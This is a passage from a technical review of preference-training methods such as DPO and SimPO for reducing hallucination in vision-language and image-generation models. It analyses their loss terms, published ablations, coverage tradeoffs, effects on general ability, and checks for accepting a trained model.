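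Every token in an output contributes to the update, and unlikely tokens contribute more than likely ones. The model gives each token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This slope is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.1 for one at 90%.

### The argument for on-policy pairs

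Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can hardly learn preferred answers that the model would not have written itself. Their argument starts from DPO's penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

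If the frozen copy's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's stays positive, the divergence grows without limit, so the trained model can't give much probability to an answer that the frozen copy would never produce.

Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the frozen copy gives it more than a small threshold probability, whoever wrote it. This allows a model to learn from outside corrections if it first becomes familiar with them. Their method, OPA-DPO, works as follows:

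1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 requests about images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the answers with as few changes as possible.
3. LLaVA-1.5 trains on the corrected answers, and on reference answers from an existing dataset, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This makes both kinds of answer more probable.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the frozen copy for preference training. The original answers are the rejected outputs.

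| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Combining fine-tuning with preference training clearly worked best, but their effects may simply add up, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning made the preference pairs easier to learn. For the 7B model, preference training reduced hallucination by 12.1 percentage points without prior fine-tuning and 11.6 points with it, which suggests simple addition. For the 13B model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which fit the on-policy argument better.

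The researchers also measured how far training moved the model, using 200 heavily corrected answers. The average KL divergence per token between the trained 7B model and the original was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after both fine-tuning and DPO. They conclude that DPO alone can't bridge the gap to the corrected answers. However, the peak learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times that for DPO, which would also have moved the model further. Running DPO alone at a higher learning rate could have distinguished between these explanations.

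Comparisons between published methods are weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues attribute RLAIF-V's good results to its on-policy pairs, but RLAIF-V also differs from other methods in its labels and images. LLaVA-RLHF, which used a separate reward network instead of DPO, also compared the model's own answers, yet 46.6% of its AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, more than before training. Nam and Jeong's test is more direct because they varied which model wrote the descriptions. The trained model's own descriptions gave the best results.

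Lu and colleagues found almost no difference when they replaced APASI's preferred answers with reference answers. Yang and colleagues would count those reference answers as on-policy because LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on them, so the result still seems compatible with the on-policy argument.

### Does the gradient vanish for unfamiliar answers?

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the training signal vanishes for such answers. In their argument, as the frozen copy's probability for the preferred answer approaches zero, the reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes to infinity and the pair's weight goes to zero. But the log-ratio starts at 0 however unlikely the answer is, so the weight starts at one half, as it does for a familiar answer. The gradient may be larger for the unfamiliar answer, because the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens have steeper slopes.

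Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight starts at one half, but argue that the first update makes the reward so large that the weight falls to nearly zero before the model is likely to generate the answer. With β at 0.1, however, the weight falls to 1% only when the two log-ratios differ by 46. If the whole difference came from the preferred answer, it would have become about 10<sup>20</sup> times as probable.

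Whether this increase is enough depends on the answer's initial probability. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 14%. The increase raises the mean to about 35%, so the model has learned a lot. If the mean starts at 0.1%, the same increase raises it to only about 0.25%, and the model will still almost never write the answer.

The pull towards the frozen copy limits how far the model can move, but doesn't remove the initial signal. A smaller β weakens this pull. The weight on a pair can also fall close to zero because the rejected answer has become much less probable, even if the preferred one has hardly changed.

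The other valid concern is that much of the training may go toward style. Suppose GPT-4V corrects a colour and also replaces "has" with "is adorned with". If LLaVA-1.5 already gives the correct colour a probability of 40%, the slope for that word is 0.6, while the slope for "adorned" may be close to 1. The new phrase can therefore affect the update more than the colour does. When the model writes both answers, the phrases it uses most appear in both the preferred and the rejected answers, and their effects tend to average out.

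Zhang and colleagues found such a mismatch in RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. They calculated an "implicit preference strength", which is negative when the untrained model favours the rejected answer. It averaged −58.5 for RLHF-V, 12.4 for P2-DPO's focus pairs and 45.6 for its noise pairs. They treat the positive values as a sign that the pairs are easy to learn. But a positive value also means the model already favours the preferred answer, so it may learn less from the pair.

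### When the model learns only from the text

Both answers in an ordinary pair describe the same photograph, so a model can learn to prefer one without using the image. For example, if the rejected descriptions mention dining tables more often than the preferred ones, the model can reduce the loss by mentioning dining tables less often for all images.

A 2024 method called mDPO addresses this by adding a comparison between two images. The answer stays the same, but one image is intact and the other distorted. Yang and colleagues adopted this idea. In its basic form, the extra loss is

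$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid x)-\beta\rho(y_w\mid \tilde{x})\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the same request with the distorted image. If training makes the answer more probable regardless of the image, both log-ratios rise equally and the loss stays at 0.69. The model can reduce it only by making the answer depend more on the intact image.

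OPA-DPO masks a random 30% of the pixels and multiplies this loss by 0.2. Without the loss, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share in which the model got stuck repeating words or sentences rose from 0.6% to 15.7%.

Weighting the image loss too heavily also caused problems. With a multiplier of 1, which mDPO uses, the share of hallucinated descriptions fell to 9.3%, but 20.8% of the descriptions got stuck and coverage fell from 47.9% to 43.5%. The amount of masking mattered much less.

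A weakness of this approach is that the loss can penalise a true statement, because an object may remain visible when random pixels are missing. P2-DPO's noise pairs do the opposite by rewarding the better answer even when the image is noisy. Both methods reduced hallucinations, so it's unclear how much either improvement depends on the intended mechanism.

P2-DPO also has a "calibration loss" that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a higher probability when shown a close-up of the relevant object than when the object is partly erased. In the ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing this loss raised the share of hallucinated descriptions from 29.3% to 33.1%.

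### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the blue car example, log-ratios of 2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, although the correct description is then only about a seventh as probable as before. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may be worse than both answers in the pair.

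Training can easily lower the probability of the preferred answer when the two answers share much of their wording. An update that makes the rejected answer less probable also affects similar phrases in the preferred one. Yang and colleagues observed this decline and found that it harmed the model's results.

Their remedy, also from mDPO, is an anchor term that considers the preferred answer alone:

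$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\delta\big)\Big]$$

With $\delta$ at 0, as in OPA-DPO, and $\beta$ at 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.60 if the preferred log-ratio is 2 and 0.80 if it is −2. With the anchor loss included, the total loss is lower when the correct description has become more probable.

In OPA-DPO, the anchor had a modest effect on hallucination. Removing it raised the share of hallucinated descriptions from 11.6% to 13.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 12.8% to 13.5% for the 13B version. The effect on repetition was clearer. The 7B model got stuck repeating itself in 6.7% of descriptions without the anchor and 0.6% with it.

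### Giving objects more weight in generated images

In a generated image, most of the 576 tokens may show background that has little to do with the error. If the prompt specifies a purple cat and the cat is blue, the tokens for the grass and sky dilute the training signal. OSPO therefore gives more weight to the tokens that show the requested objects.

Oh and colleagues locate these tokens using Janus-Pro's own attention:

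1. A parser finds the noun phrases in the prompt, such as "a purple cat".
2. While the model draws the image, a script records the attention between each phrase and the image tokens. It averages this over the attention heads and over all layers except the first five and the last five.
3. An automatic threshold divides the tokens into object and background. The script combines the areas for all the objects into one mask.
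4. The script blurs the edges and rescales the mask, so that each token $t$ gets a value $m_t$ between 0 and 1.

The masks are approximate. For the preferred images, their average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with masks from Grounded-SAM-2, a specialised tool for outlining objects, was about 0.55. But training with the Grounded-SAM-2 masks gave almost the same benchmark scores, so the rough masks seem good enough.

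The masks enter a modified SimPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Obj-SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_w)-R(y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big],$$

$$R(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}(1+\alpha m_t)\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $t$. With $\alpha$ at 1, a token in the middle of an object counts twice as much as a background token. The constant $\gamma$, set to 2.5, is the margin by which the preferred image's reward should exceed the other's. If both images start with equal rewards, the weight of the pair is therefore $\sigma(2.5)$, or 0.92, instead of DPO's 0.5.

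SimPO has no frozen copy of the model to limit how far training moves it, and it too can make both images less probable. Oh and colleagues therefore add a supervised loss, the average negative log-probability of the preferred image's tokens, with a weight of 2. This loss counters any drop in the preferred image's probability and trains the model to reproduce the whole image, including its layout.

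#### The supervised loss matters most on GenEval

| Loss for Janus-Pro-7B | T2I-CompBench++ attributes | T2I-CompBench++ layout | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.418 | 0.292 | 0.796 |
| SimPO | 0.779 | 0.416 | 0.785 |
| Object-weighted SimPO | 0.776 | 0.428 | 0.794 |
| SimPO and supervised loss | 0.755 | 0.437 | 0.827 |
| Object-weighted SimPO and supervised loss | 0.756 | 0.447 | 0.831 |

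SimPO alone greatly improved the attribute score on T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts resemble the training prompts, but left the GenEval score slightly below the untrained model's. Adding the supervised loss raised GenEval from 0.785 to 0.827. Object weighting then added only 0.004, too little to distinguish from chance.

Object weighting may help more with positions. With the supervised loss in place, it raised the GenEval position score from 0.795 to 0.828, but this category has only 100 prompts, so the gain is about three prompts.

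Oh and colleagues did not report results for training with the supervised loss alone, so fine-tuning on just the preferred images might produce much of the GenEval gain. This is a serious gap in the evidence for preference training on these pairs.

#### SimPO compared with DPO

When Oh and colleagues replaced SimPO with DPO, Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.700 on attributes and 0.808 on GenEval, compared with 0.756 and 0.830 with SimPO. Layout scores were nearly equal. Oh and colleagues attribute SimPO's advantage to the fact that it doesn't use a frozen copy of the model, which allows training to change the model more.

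The comparison isn't quite fair, because DPO trained for 500 steps and SimPO for 800. DPO's pull towards the frozen copy may also have been unusually strong. DPO normally adds up the log-ratios of all tokens, so with 576 tokens and a β of 0.5, the weight of a pair would fall to 1% once the preferred image's tokens had become about 1.6% more probable on average. A smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

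SimPO averages over length so that long answers have no advantage or disadvantage. This matters for descriptions, but not for Janus-Pro's images, which all have 576 tokens.

### Giving some pairs or sentences more weight

Some pairs are much easier than others. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found that rewards grew faster for easy pairs than for hard ones during training. They argue that the model overfits to the easy pairs and loses some of its general ability.

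One experiment used 180,000 pairs from an existing dataset. The rejected answers were either generated from weakened images or contained errors that a language model had added. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%. The share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination fell only from 36.4% to 35.7%.

DA-DPO gives each pair its own β. CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B each score both answers, and a large gap in favour of the preferred answer marks the pair as easy. The method combines the two models' gaps into a number between 0 and 1, adds 1 and multiplies β by the result. With a base β of 0.2, the effective value ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

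At the first update, a β of 0.4 gives a gradient twice as large as a β of 0.2. The gradient becomes smaller than it would be with a β of 0.2 only after the log-ratios differ by more than about 4.4. The higher β therefore doesn't simply reduce the weight of easy pairs, but gives them more influence at first and makes that influence fade faster.

With this change, 28.0% of the descriptions contained a hallucination and GQA accuracy was 59.8%. When the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs were removed instead, GQA accuracy was between 53% and 56%. DA-DPO also worked without CLIP. When LLaVA-1.5-7B alone estimated the difficulty, 29.9% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, so a model can do most of this weighting without a second model.

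Weights can also vary within an answer. OPA-DPO's image loss gives three times as much weight to sentences in which GPT-4V found a visual error. Its separate weights for the text comparison are supposed to focus training on the errors, but the published values do the opposite, with 2.5 for sentences without a hallucination and 1.0 for entirely wrong ones. For the 7B model, removing both sets of weights raised the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations only from 11.6% to 12.6%, so the weighting had a small effect.

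### Repeating the process

After training, the old pairs no longer reflect the model's mistakes. The trained model can make a new set of pairs and train on those. If the new model also replaces the frozen copy, all log-ratios return to zero and the model can move further from the original model.

Lu and colleagues ran three rounds of APASI on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They replaced 60% of the sentences with invented ones in the first round, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. Fewer replacements make the two descriptions harder to tell apart, so the task gets harder as the model improves.

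After three rounds, 31.7% of the descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 38.1% after a single round at 20%. The rate was 23.2% after a single round with 130,000 pairs. If more images are available, one large round may therefore be more effective than reusing a small set three times.

Lu and colleagues also compared the falling rate with a rising one and with fixed rates of 20% and 60%. The falling rate gave the steadiest improvement and the best final score, but they made this comparison on MM-Vet, which tests general ability. The final score of 34.4 was only 0.9 points higher than the score from the single round at 20%. Part of the improvement between rounds came from starting at 60%, a poor rate for a single round.

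OSPO gained very little from repetition:

| Janus-Pro-7B | Attributes | Layout | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.756 | 0.447 | 0.830 | 85.6 |
| Round 2 | 0.756 | 0.455 | 0.831 | 86.0 |
| Round 3 | 0.760 | 0.455 | 0.835 | 85.8 |

Each round took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with less than two hours spent on training and the rest on making the pairs. One round is enough for OSPO unless a test on a small set shows that a second helps.

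### Settings and warning signs

| Method and model | Loss | β | LoRA rank | Pairs | Epochs | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B | DPO with image and anchor terms | 0.1 | 256 | 4,800 corrected answers | 2 of fine-tuning, then 4 | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, then 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| P2-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO with calibration | 0.1 | 64 | 5,446 | Not listed | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
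| DA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO with variable β | 0.2 to 0.4 | 32 | 180,000 | 1 | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| OSPO, Janus-Pro-7B | Object-weighted SimPO and supervised loss | 5 | 64 | 20,000 | About 5 | 10<sup>−5</sup> |

An epoch is one pass through all the pairs. The β values for DPO and SimPO aren't comparable, because DPO multiplies β by a sum over tokens and SimPO multiplies it by an average. In OSPO, a higher β improved colours, shapes and textures but could make counting worse.

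The learning rates for preference training differ by a factor of 20, so copying β from one method and the learning rate from another is risky. A short run on a few hundred pairs can show whether the settings are reasonable. It helps to record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs separately, because the loss alone can hide several problems:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
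|---|---|---|
| Both outputs become less probable | The loss rewards only the difference between them | Add an anchor or a supervised loss |
| The loss drops close to zero very early | The pairs are too easy, or the wording reveals the label | Use harder pairs or vary β by difficulty |
| The preferred answer gains as much probability with a masked image as with the original | The model is learning from the text alone | Add a comparison between images |
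| Descriptions repeat themselves and don't end | The image loss is too strong, or there is no anchor | Reduce the multiplier or add an anchor |
| Accuracy on general questions falls sharply | The model has overfitted or moved too far | Stop earlier, lower the learning rate or raise β |
| Generated images improve only on prompts like those in training | The model has adapted to the prompt format | Add a supervised loss and vary the prompts |

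## Checking what improved and what got worse

A lower hallucination rate mostly means that a model names fewer absent objects. It may still get colours wrong, leave out much of the scene or have lost some of its ability to read text, so it helps to read the repeated baseline tests by type of error before looking at any average.

### Results by type of error

AVES-DPO checks attributes and relations while building its pairs, whereas SENTINEL checks only objects. To compare their effects, Lim and colleagues ran their own model and SENTINEL's published one on AMBER's yes/no questions:

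| Accuracy, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | SENTINEL | AVES-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| All attributes | 77.7% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| State, including colour and shape | 75.3% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Number | 80.7% | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| Action | 84.2% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Relations | 58.5% | 48.7% | 66.6% |

SENTINEL and AVES-DPO improved almost equally on attributes, although SENTINEL never checked attributes. Most of AVES-DPO's gain there may therefore come from something other than its attribute checks, such as a weaker tendency to answer "yes". AVES-DPO's clearest advantage over SENTINEL is on relations. AMBER has enough relation questions to rule out chance as the explanation for an eight-point gain, but those questions test only whether objects are in contact.

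SENTINEL's drop in relations is less certain, because its F1 score for relations rose from 67.7 to 70.6 in a test by Peng and colleagues. The difference in metrics can't explain the disagreement. A model with accuracy $a$ has an F1 of at most $2a/(1+a)$, so an accuracy of 48.7% allows an F1 of at most 65.5.

The two teams must have run the test differently, and their results for the untrained model also differ. In Lim and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 87.4% of the suggestions about absent objects, while Peng and colleagues' existence score implies that it rejected about 70%. Different answering instructions might explain the gap. For the 13-billion-parameter version, both teams found that SENTINEL improved performance on relations.

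Position needs a separate test, such as MME. AVES-DPO did not change LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME scores for colour (155 out of 200) or position (123.3), while SENTINEL raised each by 10 points. On such small subtasks, a 10-point gain can come from as few as two answers, so these scores are not good evidence that either method improved the model's perception of colour or position.

#### The 13B model got worse at attributes

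Training LLaVA-1.5-13B with AVES-DPO left its overall accuracy on AMBER's questions unchanged at 80.4%, but accuracy changed within categories. It rose from 63.0% to 77.5% on relations, and fell from 81.9% to 79.6% on attributes and from 80.0% to 76.0% on states.

The model's attribute scores also fell on two other tests. Its MME score for colour dropped from 170 to 155, and its MMHal-Bench score for attributes dropped from 3.33 to 2.33 out of 6. Both tests are too small to prove much on their own, but AMBER has thousands of attribute questions, so the model probably did get worse at attributes, even though the share of its Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.4% to 11.3%.

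Its MME position score also fell, from 120 to 100. This is consistent with the gain in relations, since a model can get better at judging whether a cup touches a table while getting worse at judging whether the cup is to the left of a plate.

### The trade with coverage

AVES-DPO's 5,200 pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage on AMBER from 50.5% to 40.8%, so the trained model mentioned about a fifth fewer of the objects really present. Lim and colleagues also trained on smaller and larger sets of pairs:

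| Pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| 600 | 23.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 16.1% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| 10,900 | 10.1% | 37.8% |

The tradeoff between hallucination and coverage gets worse as training continues. The first 600 pairs lowered the hallucination rate by about four points for every point of coverage lost. Going from 2,600 pairs to 5,200 reduced coverage slightly more than it reduced the hallucination rate. A user who needs complete descriptions might be better off with a model trained on 1,300 pairs.

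SENTINEL also reduces hallucination but covers fewer objects, which became clear only when another team tested it. Lim and colleagues measured the same 14.6% hallucination rate that Peng and colleagues had reported, but they also found that coverage had fallen from 50.5% to 43.7%. Peng and colleagues had instead asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how detailed the descriptions were, and the rating rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini judged only the text, so it could rate a description as detailed even if it left out half of the objects.

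### Telling better seeing from saying less

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that comparing descriptions of equal length misses most of the improvement that comes from naming fewer objects.

Lee studied published LLaVA-1.5-7B models trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. On 500 COCO images, descriptions from the first three were 75 to 93 words long, compared with 90 for the original model. But they included only 2.1 or 2.2 different kinds of object, compared with 3.2.

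A fairer comparison holds coverage equal. At every step of a description, the original model gives a score to the token that ends the text. Adding a constant to this score makes it stop earlier. Lee increased the constant until the original model covered as many objects as the trained one and then compared their hallucination rates. The share of the improvement that early stopping can reproduce is

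$$s=\frac{H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{stopped}}}{H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{trained}}},$$

where $H$ is the object-level hallucination rate.

For RLAIF-V, this rate fell from 14.4% to 3.4% after training. Stopping the original model earlier, at the same coverage as the trained model, lowered its rate to about 7.6%. Early stopping reproduces 6.7 points of the 11.0-point drop, or 61%, and the other 4.3 points are better evidence of improved accuracy.

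| Share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces | RLAIF-V | CHAIR-DPO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, at equal coverage | 61% | 77% | 86% |
| COCO, at equal length | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| AMBER, at equal coverage | 20% | 64% | 103% |

A value above 100% means the original model, when stopped early, did slightly better than the trained one. On another 500 COCO images, the shares at equal coverage were 58%, 61% and 74%, so the main finding held. HA-DPO's improvement was too small for a reliable estimate.

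Stopping early doesn't fully explain these percentages. When Lee made the first three trained models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because about 95% of the extra mentions repeated objects already in the description. The original model's description of the same image named about half of the kinds of object that these three had missed. Training seems to have made them less likely to name some objects that the original model could recognise.

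Based on Lee's averages, the original model named about 0.8 wrong kinds of object per COCO description, while RLAIF-V named about 0.2. RLAIF-V also named about 0.3 fewer correct kinds, so it removed roughly two wrong objects for each right one. A combined score that weighs omissions and false mentions equally didn't improve significantly for any of the four models, but someone who considers a false statement worse than an omission could reasonably prefer RLAIF-V.

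Lee did not test AVES-DPO, SENTINEL or APASI. In its own evaluation, AVES-DPO lost 9.7 points of coverage on AMBER, more than any of the four models Lee tested, so early stopping might explain much of its improvement too.

This check takes little compute. If the model always picks its most probable next token, one set of descriptions from the original model is enough. At each step, a script records the log-probability of ending the description and that of the most probable other token. For any constant added to the log-probability of ending, the script then cuts each description at the first step where ending would have been the most probable choice.

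#### Other evidence on saying less

Liang and colleagues labelled preference pairs with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Even at matched coverage, models trained on these labels hallucinated less than models trained on a judge model's labels, so lower coverage didn't fully explain the difference.

The way researchers build preference pairs can also drastically shorten a model's answers. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one strategy for making description pairs cut description length by more than 70%. In the published example, the short description contained no hallucinations but left out much of the scene. Two other strategies also avoided hallucinations in that example, and their descriptions were closer to the original length.

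Reducing hallucination doesn't have to reduce coverage. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on external data with a loss that penalises only the wrong phrases and keeps the other token probabilities close to the original model's. Coverage on AMBER rose from 51.0% to 53.0%, but the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 36.4% to 32.2%, a much smaller improvement than AVES-DPO's.

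They also tested EOS, a method that trains the model to end its answers sooner. It reduced hallucinations more, so that they appeared in 22.7% of descriptions, while coverage fell only to 49.1%. This supports Lee's finding that stopping earlier can produce much of the usual gain.

The problem also occurs outside preference training. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, settings that produced fewer hallucinated descriptions also tended to cover fewer objects, with a correlation of 0.73 on COCO.

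### Effects on general ability

The largest loss in these experiments is in AVES-DPO's 13-billion-parameter model, whose total score for perception on MME fell from 1,528 to 1,364. Lim and colleagues describe this as a slight decline, but it is 11% of the total, and the damage is uneven:

| MME subtask, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Before | AVES-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 132.5 | 72.5 |
| Recognising celebrities | 168.2 | 127.4 |
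| Recognising artworks | 124.3 | 101.8 |
| Position | 120.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour | 170.0 | 155.0 |
| Recognising landmarks | 147.8 | 159.3 |

The trained model scores 72.5 on reading text, which is no better than chance. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model became more cautious and relied less on outside knowledge. That could explain the losses on celebrities and artworks, but not those on colour, position and reading, which depend mainly on what is in the image. It also fits poorly with the landmark score, which rose even though recognising landmarks requires outside knowledge.

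The training settings may be part of the cause. AVES-DPO's 13B model trained with a learning rate of 3.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and batches of 8 pairs, compared with 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and 16 pairs for the 7B model. Because of the smaller batches, it received about 575 updates instead of 325. The 7B model's MME total rose from 1,456 to 1,491. SENTINEL's 13B model received about 110 updates and lost only 8 MME points. A run with fewer updates could show whether the loss in AVES-DPO's 13B model comes from the pairs or from training for too long.

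RLAIF-V preserved coverage on AMBER better than CHAIR-DPO and CSR but lost general ability. Peng and colleagues report that its score fell from 78.5% to 75.2% on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about images, and from 46.9% to 35.4% on HallusionBench, which includes charts and optical illusions. SENTINEL stayed almost level at 78.4% on VQAv2 and rose slightly to 47.6% on HallusionBench. Coverage and general ability can therefore change independently, so testing only one of them is not enough.

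#### APASI and the effect of the prompt

APASI's model became better at describing images but slightly worse at POPE's yes/no questions. Lu and colleagues then told it to describe the image before answering:

| POPE F1, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Usual prompt | Description first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| APASI, 23,000 pairs | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| APASI, three rounds | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| APASI, 130,000 pairs | 85.0 | 87.4 |

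Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more accurate descriptions lead to better answers. This is plausible, since the trained models gained more from the new prompt. But the prompt also helped the original model, and the trained ones ended up only 0.1 to 0.5 points ahead of it. POPE has enough labelling errors to make such gaps almost meaningless. The result is also a reason to test models with the prompts people will use, since a gain that requires a description first doesn't help people who ask short questions.

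APASI did better on general benchmarks. With 23,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.3 to 66.7 on MMBench and from 30.5 to 33.5 on MM-Vet. Every ability these benchmarks measure improved except mathematics and reading text. Lu and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to the training pairs, which cover objects but not characters or symbols. AVES-DPO's 13B model lost the most on reading text, so reading is worth testing separately even when the training has nothing to do with text.

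Some reported gains depend on the baseline. Lu and colleagues report a LLaVA-Bench score of 63.4 for the original model in one comparison and 65.5 in another. The trained model scored 67.3 in both, so the gain is either 3.9 or 1.8 points.

### Newer models, unfamiliar images and repeated tests

Peng and colleagues tried SENTINEL on five newer models, including LLaVA-1.6-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of Object HalBench descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from about 14–15% to 2–5%. Scores on VQAv2 and on TextVQA, which tests reading, changed by at most 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on LLaVA-1.5's weaknesses. However, the results for these models don't include coverage, attributes or relations, so the newer models may also have learned to name fewer objects.

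APASI raised MM-Vet scores for LLaVA-1.6-7B (42.5 to 44.2) and Qwen2-VL-7B (62.0 to 63.7), but these results are again not broken down by type of error. Lu and colleagues state that limited computing power kept them from testing larger models. AVES-DPO's results cover only the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The most direct test of attributes on a newer model is P2-DPO's test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the attribute score fell slightly. For newer models, the evidence that preference training corrects colours and positions therefore remains much weaker than the evidence about absent objects.

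Most of the tests also use images like those in training. AVES-DPO trains on COCO photographs, and its version of Object HalBench uses other photographs from the same collection. AMBER is a somewhat harder test because some of its images come from elsewhere, but they are still mostly everyday scenes. On HallusionBench, Sarkar and colleagues' method raised the 7B model's score by 1.9 points and SENTINEL raised it by 0.7, which suggests at most a small benefit for charts and illusions. These results don't show how well the methods would work on medical scans, product photographs or drawings.

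Repeated tests of published models have produced similar basic measurements. Sarkar and colleagues measured an object-level hallucination rate of 6.7% for HA-DPO on AMBER, and Lee separately measured 6.6%. Both found a coverage of 49.8%. Copied results are less reliable. Lu and colleagues list hallucination rates of 3.7% for HA-DPO and 7.2% for a method called CLIP-DPO, while Peng and colleagues list 6.7% for HA-DPO and 3.7% for CLIP-DPO. Lu and colleagues may have mixed up the two methods.

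Repeated tests can also reveal losses that the original researchers missed. Sarkar and colleagues found that HA-DPO had lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 58.3% to 56.7%, a statistically significant drop. But all these tests used models that had already been trained. Nobody in these comparisons rebuilt the AVES-DPO, SENTINEL or APASI pairs from scratch and trained a new model on them, so the tests don't show whether the methods work when other researchers apply them.

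### Accepting or rejecting a trained model

A fair decision compares the two models question by question. Suppose training corrects $f$ wrong answers and spoils $b$ right ones. As a rough rule, the change is unlikely to be chance if

$$|f-b|>2\sqrt{f+b}.$$

If 90 answers were corrected and 60 became wrong, the difference of 30 is above the threshold of about 24, so the model has probably improved. If the counts are 80 and 70, the difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. When there are several questions about each image, errors tend to occur together, so the difference should be clearly above the threshold to count as an improvement.

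This calculation should be done separately for each type of error, because otherwise fixed errors in relations can hide new errors in attributes. For a unified model, the tests should cover both describing and generating images, since training on one can harm the other. The limits below are rules of thumb, and the intended use may justify stricter ones.

| Check | Accept | Reject or retrain |
|---|---|---|
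| Absent objects | The model hallucinates less than the original does at equal coverage | Early stopping reproduces the whole improvement |
| Coverage | It stays within about two points of the baseline, or users can accept the loss | The last batch of pairs cost as much coverage as it removed hallucinations |
| Colour, shape, number and position | Each holds steady or improves, for both true and false suggestions | Any type falls by more than chance, even if the average rises |
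| General questions and reading text | Scores stay level | Any skill that users need drops clearly or approaches guessing |
| Prompts | The gain holds with the wording that people will use | The gain appears only with a special prompt |
| Unfamiliar images | The gain holds on a few hundred images from the intended use | The gain appears only on photographs like those in training |
| Check by hand | A person who doesn't know which model wrote which description finds fewer errors | The person finds new kinds of error, or padding in place of objects |
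| Second training run | A different random seed gives similar results | The gain disappears or a new loss appears |

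## Self-constructed or external data: reliability and cost

Comparing published results is an unreliable way to tell whether a model's own data work better than external data. For example, the reported results for POVID, which gets most of its errors from GPT-4V, vary between papers. Three papers report that LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in about 51% of its Object HalBench descriptions before training. For the same model after POVID training, Lu and colleagues list 33.6% and Nam and Jeong list 31.6%, but Lim and colleagues measured 45.8%. APASI's basic version reached 38.1%, so POVID looks better or worse than APASI depending on the paper.

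Better evidence comes from studies that changed one aspect of the data, such as who wrote or labelled the answers, and kept most of the rest the same.

### Who should write the answers?

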